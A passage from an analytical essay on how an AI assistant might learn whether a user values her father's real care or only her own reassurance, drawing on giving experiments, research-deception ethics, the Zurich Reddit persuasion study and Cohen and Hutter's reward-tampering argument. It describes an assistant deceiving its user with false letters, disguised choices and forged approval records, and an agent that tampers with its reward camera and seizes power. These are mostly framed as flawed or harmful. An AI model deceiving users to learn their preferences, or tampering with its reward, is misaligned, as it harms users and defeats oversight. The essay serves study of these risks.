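The table leaves out a third possibility, that Ana wants to *believe* her father has company. She would then reduce her gift when she heard about the fund, because she would believe he was already well provided for. She would also reduce it if she cared about what his afternoons were actually like.

The Pittsburgh result is ambiguous in the same way. The students knew how much money would go to the child, so those the model classes as altruists may have valued either the child having books or their own belief that she had them. In these studies, "altruism" means caring about the total that a charity provides, whoever pays for it. This is compatible with the experience hypothesis if the donor knows the total.

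Changing the size of the hidden benefit has a similar limitation. For 30 dollars, the assistant could offer Ana one afternoon of company for her father in some months and eight in others. If only the act of giving pleases her, she should be equally willing to pay each time. If she is more willing to pay for eight, she may want her father to have more company, or she may prefer the more pleasant belief. The price must stay fixed because a larger payment might itself feel better. *The Shape of Warm Glow* (Carpenter, 2018) estimates from a fundraiser that, among participants who gave mainly for the warm glow, the glow grew with the donation, but at a decreasing rate.

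| Change to the offer | Ana wants him to have company | Ana enjoys giving | Ana enjoys believing he has company |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight afternoons for the price of one | more willing | no change | more willing |
| a fund already pays for visits | less willing | no change | less willing |
| she will forget the choice at once | no change | less willing | much less willing |

We can tell whether a person wants something to be true or wants to believe it is true only if she will forget the choice. If Ana knows she will forget within ten minutes that she paid for someone to keep her father company in the afternoons, she cannot be paying for years of pleasant thoughts about it. She might still enjoy those ten minutes or want to avoid feeling guilty during them, but the assistant can estimate how much that could be worth. If she would pay 60 dollars for an enjoyable four-hour evening, she values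 pleasure at about 15 dollars an hour, so ten minutes would be worth 2.50 dollars, or 25 dollars if the pleasure were ten times as intense. If she paid 200 dollars, knowing she would forget the choice and never hear about the company her father received, her own experience would be a poor explanation.

The assistant can't make her forget, and even if it could, a missing 200 dollars in her bank account might remind her. It could instead hide the choice among dozens of small spending decisions and hope she forgets it. But this works only if she expects to forget when she decides, and drawing her attention to the forgetting would make the choice more memorable. So it is easier to ask her to imagine that she will forget, although her answer would then have the weaknesses of answers about imagined cases.

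Several critics of Batson, cited in the notes to a 2017 book on altruism from Atlantic Books, have raised related objections. Wallach and Wallach, for example, argued in a 1991 article that altruism exists but that social psychology experiments cannot demonstrate it. According to the same notes, one experiment is not affected if participants later think about what became of Katie, the person in need, but that can't be right for every such experiment. If thinking about Katie later would be pleasant for those who had helped her and painful for those who had not, someone who cared only about their own experience would have a reason to help.

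A more philosophical reply is that giving to her father would not please Ana unless she already cared about him. Batson and Shaw support part of this by pointing out that even if people always feel pleasure when they reach a goal, it doesn't follow that pleasure was the goal. So if Ana feels pleasure after choosing the visitor, that isn't evidence of whether she chose him for the pleasure. Someone brought up to believe that good daughters pay for such things might enjoy paying without caring whether the visitor ever came.

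### When other people find out

Ana may also be paying so that somebody else thinks well of her. Economists often study giving with the dictator game, in which a "dictator" divides money with a receiver who has no say. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators leave a 10-dollar game and take 9 dollars instead. The receiver would then get nothing and never know about the game. Across two studies, about a third of the dictators were willing to leave.

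A dictator who wanted the most money could have stayed and kept all 10 dollars, and one who wanted the receiver to have some could have stayed and given it. Leaving makes sense for someone who would have felt obliged to give, or who disliked the thought of a disappointed receiver. For example, a dictator who would have given 4 dollars ends up with 6 if she stays and 9 if she leaves. Her gift would have looked like concern for the receiver's income, but she no longer wanted to make it once the receiver would not know.

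A receiver's disappointment is a fact about the world, and a person might care about it for its own sake, so this is not clear evidence for the experience hypothesis. The same problem applies to Li and Cox's *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, which kept the payoffs the same and found that more people betrayed someone who had trusted them when that person would not be able to tell.

Ana's father should not know who pays for his visitor. Otherwise she may pay so that he thinks well of her or does not feel neglected, even if company in itself matters little to her. Some people would probably still give under such secrecy. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) compared an ordinary anonymous dictator game with one in which the receivers were not told where the money came from and did not know they were in an experiment. Some dictators gave in the second game too.

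The assistant, however, always knows what Ana chose, because it is trying to learn about her in particular. Crumpler and Grossman could identify students by code numbers because they only wanted to know how much people give on average. Ana may pay for the visitor because she wants the assistant to think of her as a devoted daughter, and the assistant has no easy way to rule this out.

### Choosing not to know

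The assistant can also let Ana decide whether to find out what a choice would do before she makes it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) changed the dictator game so that people could click a button, free of charge, to learn how their choice would affect the other player. Many did not click it, and fair choices became less common. A later double-blind experiment confirmed this.

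An honest version for Ana might involve two visitors, one of whom charges less. The assistant does not yet know whether the cheaper one is as kind to old people as the other, but it can find out for free. The letters will not mention the visitor, whichever one she hires. The question is whether she wants the assistant to find out before she chooses.

If she values outcomes, she should say yes, because the answer is free and may help her choose better for her father. If she values experiences, she has a reason to say no. Without asking, she can hire the cheaper visitor and hope for the best, whereas a bad answer would leave her with a higher bill or an uneasy conscience. A "no" is therefore evidence that she values experiences, unless she simply trusts the assistant to have picked two kind people. A "yes" is weaker evidence that she values outcomes, since doubt may bother her more than the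 bill would.

### Secrecy and trust

Charging a customer for something she can never check looks a lot like fraud, so Ana would be sensible to hesitate. If she refuses out of distrust, the assistant may mistake this for indifference to her father. Suppose her a is 0.3 and the two options offer equal improvements, so that better letters are worth 0.3 to her and a visit that is certain to happen is worth 0.7. If she thinks the visitor will come with probability q, the visit is worth only 0.7q. She will choose the letters if q is below about 0.43, even though she cares more than twice as much about her father as about her own experience.

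The giving experiments in Minnesota and Pittsburgh dealt with this by having a randomly chosen participant walk with an experimenter to post the cheques. In Pittsburgh, this monitor also signed a statement that the experimenters had followed the procedures, and the department displayed it with the Red Cross's receipt. When Crumpler and Grossman asked participants whether they believed their money would reach the charity, agreement averaged 4.6 on a five-point scale. In Ana's case, an accountant could confirm once a year that the visitor had been paid and had turned up, without saying how the afternoons went.

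Such a receipt removes distrust as a reason for Ana to refuse, which makes her choice better evidence of what she values. But it also strengthens her belief that her father has company, which weakens the evidence because she may be paying for that belief rather than for his company.

Ana must also believe that the assistant will keep quiet. If she expects a carer to tell her about the visitor one day, she may pay for him to enjoy hearing about it, even if she cares only about her own experience. The assistant therefore has to refuse to tell her if she asks later, which is uncomfortable when she is asking about her own father. The assistant could not honourably stay silent if the visitor found him on the floor, so the terms need an exception for emergencies, and the hidden part of his life has to be limited to small comforts.

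## Staged situations and the deception they involve

When the assistant offered Ana an unreported visitor, it withheld the results but told her the truth about the terms. It could go further and make her believe something false. In a staged divergence, the assistant arranges a situation in which Ana's experience differs from the facts, and watches how she responds. For example, it might write to her that her father has had a fall when he is well. Because she would believe the letter, the test would not depend on how well she can imagine receiving one.

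A staged divergence can take four forms, depending on what Ana knows about it and when.

| Form | Example | What Ana knows when she responds |
|---|---|---|
| undisclosed | a false letter about a fall, never corrected | nothing |
| disclosed afterwards | the same letter, corrected on Sunday and followed by an offer | by the time of the offer, that the letter was false |
| agreed to in advance | a drill, with one false letter at some point in the next six months | that any bad letter may be the drill |
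| openly simulated | a month of invented letters for her to respond to | that all of it is invented |

The assistant learns nothing from a secret false letter alone, just as it learns nothing from any other divergence that Ana doesn't know about. It would have to follow the letter with an offer that separates the hypotheses. Suppose the letter falsely says that he is lonely, and the assistant then offers her a choice between better letters and company for him that it will never report on. This offer would separate the hypotheses even without the lie.

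The lie only makes company seem more valuable, which raises the value of a above which Ana would prefer the letters. If the letters would improve by 0.4 and the lie raises the apparent benefit of company from 0.2 to 0.6, this threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.6, so the assistant can test a higher value of a. But the assistant can reach the same threshold without lying by offering a third of the improvement in the letters.

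If the assistant later corrects the false letter, Ana will have lived through a week in which her father was well and she thought he wasn't. She can then judge such a week from memory, which is the best argument for this form. But the correction also changes her opinion of the assistant. As before, if her a is 0.3, she prefers an unreported visit to equally improved letters only while she is more than about 43 per cent sure that the visitor will come. If learning of the deception lowers her confidence from 90 to 40 per cent, she will choose the letters, which she can see for herself. The assistant may then mistake her loss of trust for a preference for experiences.

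Ana might agree to a drill in which, once in the next 26 weeks, the assistant sends her a false bad letter and corrects it the same evening. If her father has a bad week one time in ten, she can expect about 2.5 true bad letters and one false one. She will then think each bad letter has a 29 per cent chance of being the drill, so she may react less strongly than usual and be slow to act on a true one. The drill can still give her some idea of how much a bad letter upsets her, which people often overestimate. It doesn't show whether she values experiences or outcomes, because she might telephone the neighbour in either case.

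Her choice between two drills might show more. The assistant could offer her either a false bad letter in a week when her father is well or a false good letter in a week when he is slightly unwell. If she values only her experience, she will prefer the good letter. If she values outcomes, she has reason to choose the bad letter, because the good one might stop her from helping him. She would choose knowing what each option involves, before the assistant had deceived her about anything.

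In an open simulation, Ana makes decisions about letters and events that she knows the assistant has invented. This is a hypothetical question played out over time. There is some evidence that people behave in simulations much as they do when they think the situation is real. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, analysed games about sharing money, punishing unfairness and confronting a selfish player. In some of their studies, they let participants think the other players were real and told them the truth afterwards. In others, they said at the start that the other players were fictitious and asked participants to act as if they were real. Only one of seven measures differed significantly. Participants who thought the other players were real would accept an offer about 0.39 lower, on a scale from 0 to 9.50 dollars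 or euros.

That result is less reassuring than it seems, because only 249 of the 1,843 players were in the deceptive studies, so the comparison could have missed large differences. For example, the odds that deceived players would share anything could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.28 to 1.42 times those of the others. The games also mattered much less than a letter about one's father, since nobody could win more than 1.25 dollars or euros in a game.

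### Disguising one choice as another

An assistant that wants only what is best for a person may still have a reason to mislead her. Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell studied assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. They found that in some of these games the assistant does best by hiding information from the person in order to learn what she wants. They call this observation interference.

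Their definition compares how informative two signals are. A blurred photograph of Ana's father is less informative than a sharp one, because anyone could blur the sharp one, but nobody could reliably recover it from the blurred one. In general, let P(·|s) and Q(·|s) be the probabilities of the signals a person may receive from two different sources when the world is in state s. Q is at most as informative as P if a single procedure, possibly involving chance, turns signals from P(·|s) into signals with the probabilities Q(·|s) in every state s. The procedure may use the signal but not the state. P is strictly more informative if, in addition, no such procedure turns Q's signals into P's.

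An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects on the world and on immediate reward but would give the person a strictly more informative signal, whatever she does.

In the relevant example, a person wants to run a job on one of two computers. Each is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by either Intel or AMD. She has a strong preference between GPUs and CPUs and a weak one between Intel and AMD, but the assistant knows neither. She chooses a computer for her first job while the assistant watches. Later, the assistant has to choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for her.

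Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines, one from each maker. The assistant can show them as they are or make one look like a GPU machine. Getting her favourite of the two CPU machines is worth 1 to her, and getting her favourite type for the later job is worth 10. If she is equally likely to have either preference, the expected values are as follows.

| What the assistant does | First job | Later job | Total |
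|---|---|---|---|
| shows both machines as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| shows both as they are and learns her preference by asking | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With honest information, she picks her favourite maker, and the assistant has to guess about the later job. With the disguise, she picks the type she prefers. She then gets her favourite maker only half the time, but the assistant learns what it needs to know for the later job.

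The two of them could also reach 10.5 without the disguise or a question if she used her choice as a code. The first machine would mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second "I prefer CPUs", whoever made them. But they would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore her own preference between the two machines. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible. They say that a person "acts naively" if she takes the option with the best immediate reward whenever her choice does not affect how the world develops. Such a person would not pick a worse machine to send a message.

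Their Proposition 5.2 states that there is a game in which, for every optimal pair of policies (complete rules for how each player acts), the person does not act naively, the assistant interferes with her observations, or both. The game also has an optimal pair in which she acts naively and the assistant interferes. This remains true even if the assistant can send her any message it likes, because the assistant lacks information about her preferences, which has to come from her.

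The proposition covers interference by a single action and interference by a policy as a whole. Sometimes a single action hides information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from it. If the assistant always deletes unsuitable carers from a list, Ana can no longer see everyone who is available, but if she knows the rule, she can tell who is suitable. The disguised computer, however, counts as interference even when one judges the policy as a whole.

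According to Theorem 5.3, if both players can send each other everything they privately know, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the person acts naively, taking what she sees at face value, and the assistant doesn't interfere. In the example, she says which type she prefers, and the total rises to 11.

Emmons and colleagues qualify this conclusion. They point out that sending messages to the person takes time and effort, and that the assistant and the person may sometimes misunderstand each other. They write that it would be reasonable for the assistant in the example to just ask if it had one decision to make, but they have in mind an assistant with many decisions, which would have to keep interrupting.

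Either difficulty could reverse the ranking in the table. The disguise would be better than asking if answering left Ana more than 0.5 points worse off, or if the assistant misunderstood her answer more than one time in twenty, because each misunderstanding loses 10 points on the later job. Ana's answers about imagined cases are probably less reliable than that, so these figures might give an assistant a reason to deceive her. However, they count no harm from the disguise beyond the lost half point.

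Emmons and colleagues write of "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy, or has accurate probabilities for the policies it might have, can still form accurate probabilities about the world. The interference makes her less certain, but not systematically wrong. If she knew that a letter always said the opposite of the truth, she would learn as much from it as from an honest one. Ana is in this position during a drill she has agreed to, when she can work out that a bad letter has a 29 per cent chance of being false, but not when she thinks all letters are honest and one isn't.

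### Adapting the example to Ana

Both of the person's preferences in the computer example are about which machine she gets, so the example does not concern experience and outcome. In an adapted version, the assistant might have only two things to offer Ana one month, letters with photographs or letters with longer descriptions. Her choice between these would not show how much she cares about her father's actual condition, so the assistant falsely describes the second option as an afternoon visitor whom it will never mention again. If she picks the visitor, the assistant has evidence for the outcome hypothesis that it can use for the rest of the year.

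The adaptation is flawed because the assistant could use Ana's money to hire a real visitor, whereas in the original example it can't produce a GPU machine that isn't there. A disguise is useful only when the real alternative is unavailable or would be wrong, as a week of actual neglect would be.

The lie also does more than half a point of harm. Ana would believe that her father had company when he had none. She might tell the neighbour to stop looking in on him, which would leave him lonelier than before.

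The definition also fits Ana badly if the experience hypothesis is true. It compares actions that differ only in information and have the same effects on the world and on reward. But if Ana's reward depends on what she believes, a true letter and a false one affect her reward differently, and a false letter about a fall is itself a harm the assistant has done to her.

### Who bears the cost

A pleasant lie that Ana never discovers does her no harm if she cares only about her own experience, but it may harm her if she cares about how the world is. So far, the outcome hypothesis has been about her father's condition, and by that measure a lie that doesn't affect his condition does not harm her. But whether the assistant she relies on is honest with her is also a fact about the world. Many people who care whether their beliefs are true would care about that too, and for them the deception is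 part of the harm.

The test also does nothing for Ana if she values outcomes. In the earlier choice, better care is worth 8 to her on either hypothesis, while brighter reports are worth 10 on the experience hypothesis and 0 on the outcome hypothesis. Without further evidence, the assistant chooses the care. Suppose the assistant could learn for certain which hypothesis is true by secretly lying to Ana, and that the lie would harm her by an amount h if she values outcomes.

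| | Experience hypothesis | Outcome hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| no test | 8 | 8 |
| secret test | 10 | 8 − h |

With even odds, the test is worth 1 − h/2 on average, so an assistant that looks only at averages will lie whenever h is below 2. But Ana benefits only if she doesn't mind being deceived. If she does mind, the test only harms her, and the assistant has wronged her in order to find out that she minds.

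Confessing afterwards has the opposite effect. It ends Ana's contentment if she values only experience, though the assistant owes her the truth if she values outcomes. By then the assistant has some idea which she values, but if it confesses only to people it thinks value outcomes, it will misjudge some people and leave them deceived when they would have wanted to know.

### Rules for deceiving the people one studies

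Psychologists have had to decide how far they may deceive participants. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association, which the University of Virginia reproduces on its website, permits deception under certain conditions:

- The study must have significant scientific, educational or applied value that justifies the deception, and there must be no feasible and effective way to do it without deception.
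- Psychologists may not deceive prospective participants about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when someone's participation ends and at the latest when they finish collecting data. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

The code was not written for AI assistants, but it is a useful standard. A false letter about a fall would very likely break its rule on severe distress. The unreported visitor is an honest alternative. Under the right to withdraw data, if Ana objected, the assistant would have to return to the probabilities it held before the test.

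The explanation afterwards is called debriefing. The association's 1982 principles, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, require investigators to try to remove any misconceptions. If investigators have good reason to delay the explanation, they take on a special responsibility to watch for damaging consequences. Ana's assistant could tell her within the hour that her father had not fallen, but she might still wonder whether the next letter was true.

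Debriefing also comes too late for consent. Athabasca University's *Principle E* notes that participants might have refused to take part if they had known the truth. According to Wendler's *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, everyone agrees that researchers must respect people's autonomy by informing them honestly, but doing so makes some research impossible.

Experimental economists are stricter, for a different reason. Wilson (2014), in *The meaning of deceive*, explains that they avoid deception so that participants respond to the money on offer and not to suspicions about the experimenter. They do not claim a moral objection to dishonesty as such. If one laboratory lies, participants may distrust the next one, so economists treat participants' trust as a shared resource. The ban is mostly informal. According to *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban* (2015), journals almost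 never publish studies that use explicit deception, and funders hardly ever support them.

Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics*, surveyed 788 researchers and 445 students who had taken part in experiments. They argued for a more nuanced rule than a complete ban, as *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* reports, and found some support for deception when the data are important and future participants will not be much affected. The guilt study cites them to defend its own method, in which the experimenters chose numbers and presented them to players as other players' expectations.

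### Whether deceived people answer differently later

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested the economists' worry in *To deceive or not to deceive*. They recruited 261 people from a Berkeley laboratory that promises its participants honest instructions. About half played a trust game with one another for money. The rest thought they were doing the same, but a computer made their partners' moves, and the researchers told them so at the end. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to another experiment.

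Of those deceived, 51 per cent came back, compared with 58 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among women the figures were 43 and 66 per cent, a difference harder to attribute to chance. Deceived men were, if anything, more likely to return than other men. In the second experiment, the deceived participants gave away about as much money as the others and cooperated about as often, but 14 per cent of them made inconsistent choices between gambles, compared with 3 per cent of the others. Perhaps they had stopped taking the research seriously. Because so many participants did not return, Jamison and colleagues could not tell whether the deception had changed how people behaved or only which of them came back.

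*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) reports that a later replication by Barrera and Simpson lost only 8 per cent of its participants between the two stages and found no differences in behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues also ran two experiments, in which 927 and 1,209 online workers reported coin flips or die rolls and could earn more by lying. Some workers learned the true purpose of the study, some received incomplete information and some were given a false purpose. In the second experiment, another group read that the study was about juggling clowns, which was meant to make them suspicious. None of this had a reliable effect on how honestly people reported. Those who remembered being deceived in earlier studies were more suspicious but no less honest.

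The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) of more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools. Past deception did not predict who would be suspicious, and suspicious people played much like trusting ones. The data favoured no effect of suspicion on behaviour over an effect by more than 30 to 1.

So deception in one study seems to have little effect on people's behaviour in the next, at least in small games with strangers. This is limited evidence about how Ana would react, because a different researcher ran the second stage of the Berkeley experiment, whereas Ana's next letter would come from the assistant that had lied to her. She also relies on those letters to know whether her father needs help, and she has no other source to check them against.

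Perhaps more relevant, deception at Berkeley seemed to discourage people from returning mainly when they had also earned little. Jamison and colleagues suggest that these people may have suspected the researchers of rigging their earnings too. The evidence for this pattern is weak, since it disappears after a correction for the number of comparisons, but such suspicion would be reasonable. If Ana learned that the assistant had invented a fall, she might well wonder whether the good weeks were real.

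### The University of Zurich study

In 2025, the public learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had tested how persuasive AI is on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers had used language models to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posted more than a thousand comments under invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

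The researchers misled the models too. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". A draft of the results claimed that the models' comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often people marked their view as changed. The draft also noted that users had never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments.

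The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March, when the researchers wrote to them. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study as important to society. The moderators complained to the university and asked for disciplinary action, a public apology and a promise not to publish, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. They told the forum's users about the experiment in late April.

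The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of the *Washington Post*. An ethics committee that reviewed the project beforehand warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, the university explained in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers did not follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

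The lack of complaints from users was weak evidence that the experiment was harmless, because people can't object to a deception they don't know about. Ana would not complain about a false letter either. The users' anger when they found out does not show that they valued outcomes, since finding out is itself an unpleasant experience. But it does show that a secret test can be very unpopular with the people in it, and the decision not to publish also removed much of the benefit the researchers had used to justify the experiment.

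### The case for limited deception

The Zurich study is easy to criticize, and the best arguments for deception concern milder cases. People may behave differently when they know what a researcher is looking for. Ana, for example, may answer as the devoted daughter she would like to be. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that deception can also replace a worse wrong, because researchers can claim that someone is being harmed instead of harming anyone. Sending a false letter about neglect is certainly better than neglecting someone.

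Many participants also accept some deception. In the second experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, 78 per cent said researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose. A contributor to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, argues that psychologists already face stricter ethical checks than lawyers, politicians and journalists, who routinely deceive people.

These arguments support deception only when there is no honest way to get a useful answer, and even its defenders generally call it a last resort. Rahwan and colleagues cite evidence that researchers who study honesty and helpfulness often have honest methods available but don't use them. Ana's assistant can make real offers whose results she won't learn, run open simulations or arrange a drill. When the alternative was the honest care plan, a perfect answer was worth only 1 to her, and less if the assistant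 could find a good compromise. Deceiving her would risk her trust in every later letter for that small gain.

Participants' tolerance of deception also has limits. In the same experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, only 54 per cent of participants thought other workers would agree with researchers giving a false purpose for a study. Participants were most concerned about researchers giving people false information about themselves or measuring them without their knowledge. Sending Ana a false letter about her father and then secretly observing what she does is closer to those practices than to putting a misleading title on a questionnaire.

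A psychologist also has a reason for secrecy that the assistant lacks. The benefits of research go mostly to other people, who can't consent on a participant's behalf. Here the benefit is supposed to go to Ana, so she can decide whether the answer is worth an evening of needless worry. She can also set terms, such as that a drill may fake a missed lunch but never a stroke. An ethics committee protects participants partly because it is independent of the researcher, and an assistant that approved its own lies would have no such check.

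If the only worry is that Ana will act differently because she knows she is being tested, the assistant may not need to lie. Rahwan and colleagues distinguish explicitly misleading people from leaving out the hypothesis, and in their experiments, telling people a false purpose changed their honesty no more than giving them incomplete information did. The assistant could offer Ana the nurse or the brighter letters without mentioning what it hopes to learn from her choice, and explain if she asks.

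## Learning by manipulating experience

An assistant willing to deceive Ana might test the experience hypothesis more directly, by giving her the experience without the outcome and seeing whether she is satisfied. For example, in a week when the carers have neglected her father, it could write to her that he is well and wait for her reply.

Ana believes the letter and is pleased, as she would be under either hypothesis. But an assistant that treats her approval as a measure of her reward will think the letter has distinguished the two hypotheses. It will reason that she seems to have received the full reward of a good week even though the week wasn't good, so her father's condition can't have mattered to her.

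Suppose Ana approves of 95 per cent of weeks with a good letter and 10 per cent of weeks with a bad one, regardless of how her father is doing or what she values. Suppose also that the assistant wrongly assumes that someone who valued outcomes would approve of only 10 per cent of weeks of neglect, even with a good letter. It will then treat her approval of a week of neglect with a false good letter as favouring the experience hypothesis by 9.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, it will be 90 per cent sure of that hypothesis after she approves of one such week and 99.9 per cent sure after three, although the correct probability is still 50 per cent.

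The error is also always in the same direction. If Ana is unhappy with a letter containing false good news, the assistant can decide that the letter was unconvincing and write a more convincing one. If it instead tells her that her father is ill when he is well, she will be upset, and it will conclude that his health matters to her only if she hears about it. Her approval depends only on the letters in all four kinds of week, so an assistant that estimated a from her approval would put it at 1, even if her true a were 0.

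### The paper between the box and the camera

The nearest published argument concerns an artificial agent's own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If we send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies us, it may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied us. They add that "no observation can refute that".

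In an article reprinted by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The far explanation of the agent's past rewards is that they equal the number on the box, and the near explanation is that they equal the number the camera reads. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent's experience supports both explanations equally.

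To find out which explanation is right, the agent can put a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the far explanation. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

Cohen goes through the assumptions in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. They are roughly these:

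1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, has to work out in its first few attempts at each one what earns points.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. It wouldn't bother with a test if it cared only about its next five rewards and thought one explanation a billion times likelier than the other.
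3. It doesn't consider the far explanation much more plausible than the near one to begin with.
4. It can test them cheaply.
5. It can gain enough power to secure the signal, and it can outwit people who try to stop it. (Cohen lists these as two assumptions.)

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper, and the fifth makes the result dangerous. Such an agent could always use more energy to further reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person would interfere with the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would leave no energy for us.

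The argument depends on all its assumptions, and Cohen doesn't claim that they must hold. He has designed an agent that violates the second one. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

Teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count is also hard. One interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards were false. Cohen replied that the agent would have to receive this message somehow, perhaps through a button. The near explanation would then become "my reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits everything the agent has observed. Enough such corrections might make the near explanation so complicated that the agent stopped considering it. Cohen said he would like people to study whether that could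 work.

### From the agent's reward to Ana's

Ana's case is adapted from this agent's but differs in one crucial way. In the box example, the agent reaches the right conclusion about its reward, because its program maximises whatever number arrives through the camera, including one written on paper. Ana's approval is only evidence of what she values. When a false letter pleases her, the assistant learns how she responds to letters, and she would respond the same way if she cared only about her father.

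Extending the same reasoning one step makes the mistake clearer. Her father's condition affects the letter, the letter affects Ana's experience, and her experience affects the approval the assistant records. Suppose that after testing a false letter, the assistant makes Ana miserable for a week and forges her approval in its records.

| What Ana might value | After a false good letter that she approves of | After forged approval of a miserable week |
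|---|---|---|
| her father's condition | seems refuted | seems refuted |
| her own experience | survives | seems refuted |
| the approval in the assistant's records | survives | survives |

The false letter and the forgery both mistakenly treat the recorded approval as the thing Ana wants. If the false letter were a sound test, the forgery would be too, and it would show that Ana cares only about entries in a file, not about her father or her own happiness, which nobody would accept.

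In theory, an assistance game avoids this mistake because the assistant's payoff is Ana's actual reward, which the assistant never observes directly. But Cohen thinks a version of the problem affects systems that infer goals from what people do. In the interview, he describes an inverse reinforcement learner that watches recorded human actions. It might conclude that people chose those actions for their good effects in the world, or that they chose them so that human-like actions would be entered into the machine, since the actions reliably had that effect too. The learner again has reason to test which explanation is right, though the test would be different. Cohen allows that such a learner may be more likely to dismiss the second explanation as implausible from the start.

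Ana's case is harder in that respect. It would be bizarre for her to write to the assistant just to put her messages in its records. But people do value their own experiences, so the assistant can't dismiss the experience hypothesis as a misunderstanding of how rewards reach it.

Cohen is fairly relaxed about an agent that tries to keep a person satisfied. He says this would not be quite what we want, but would at least require a pretty good world. That may be true if the person can see the world for herself, but a convincing letter would be enough to satisfy Ana about her father's care, even if the care were poor.

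Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the agent can test without risking much reward also needs another look. If Ana's assistant measures reward by her approval, secretly neglecting her father for a week appears to lose no reward, because she approves of that week as much as any other with a good letter. But on the outcome hypothesis she loses a whole good week, and her father is worse off on either hypothesis.

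### Objections to the argument about reward

The interviewers presented Cohen with an objection from posts by Alex Turner and others, that trained systems do not pursue reward. On this view, training uses reward to select among possible systems, and the selected system need not want reward or even know that it exists. Similarly, someone could pick the dog that does a trick best from a litter of ten, breed from it, and repeat this for generations. No dog would learn to want a treat, because none would ever receive one.

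Cohen replies that a system that has to learn new goals as it goes must treat some of its observations as evidence of what the goal is. In a series of new video games, that evidence might be the score on the screen. The score is something physical that the system can interfere with, whether or not we call it reward. Cohen also argues that a system that isn't trying to get reward is unlikely to get far more of it than any person could.

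The interviewers then point out that natural selection favours people who have many descendants, but most people don't make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program can test a system on imagined situations and remove weaknesses before they matter. He expects future training methods to be much faster than evolution at discarding systems that neglect reward.

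The first reply is stronger here. Turner's objection is a reason to doubt that any particular trained system will care about its reward signal, but Ana's assistant has to find out what she wants, so it must treat something as evidence of her goal. If that evidence is her thanks, it has a motive to produce thanks. The reply about outperforming people is more speculative, because a system could get a lot of reward by pursuing something that happened to accompany reward in training.

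Another objection is that prior knowledge may favour the far explanation. Cohen accepts this for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory that includes a planet with a computer that evaluates the game, so a rational program would assume the simpler explanation and never test the other. But an agent that works in the world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the near explanation adds little complexity.

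Ana's assistant likewise has to predict what she will believe after reading a letter, or it couldn't write clearly. It therefore needs almost nothing extra to represent the experience hypothesis. It might still start out 90 per cent sure of the outcome hypothesis, that a daughter who pays for her father's care wants him to be well. If it then misreads her approval as before, one false letter brings it to about even odds, and a second makes it 91 per cent sure of the experience hypothesis. A sensible starting opinion delays the error by a week or two. An assistant that recognised the letters as uninformative would stay at 90 per cent however many it sent.

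### Feedback that follows belief

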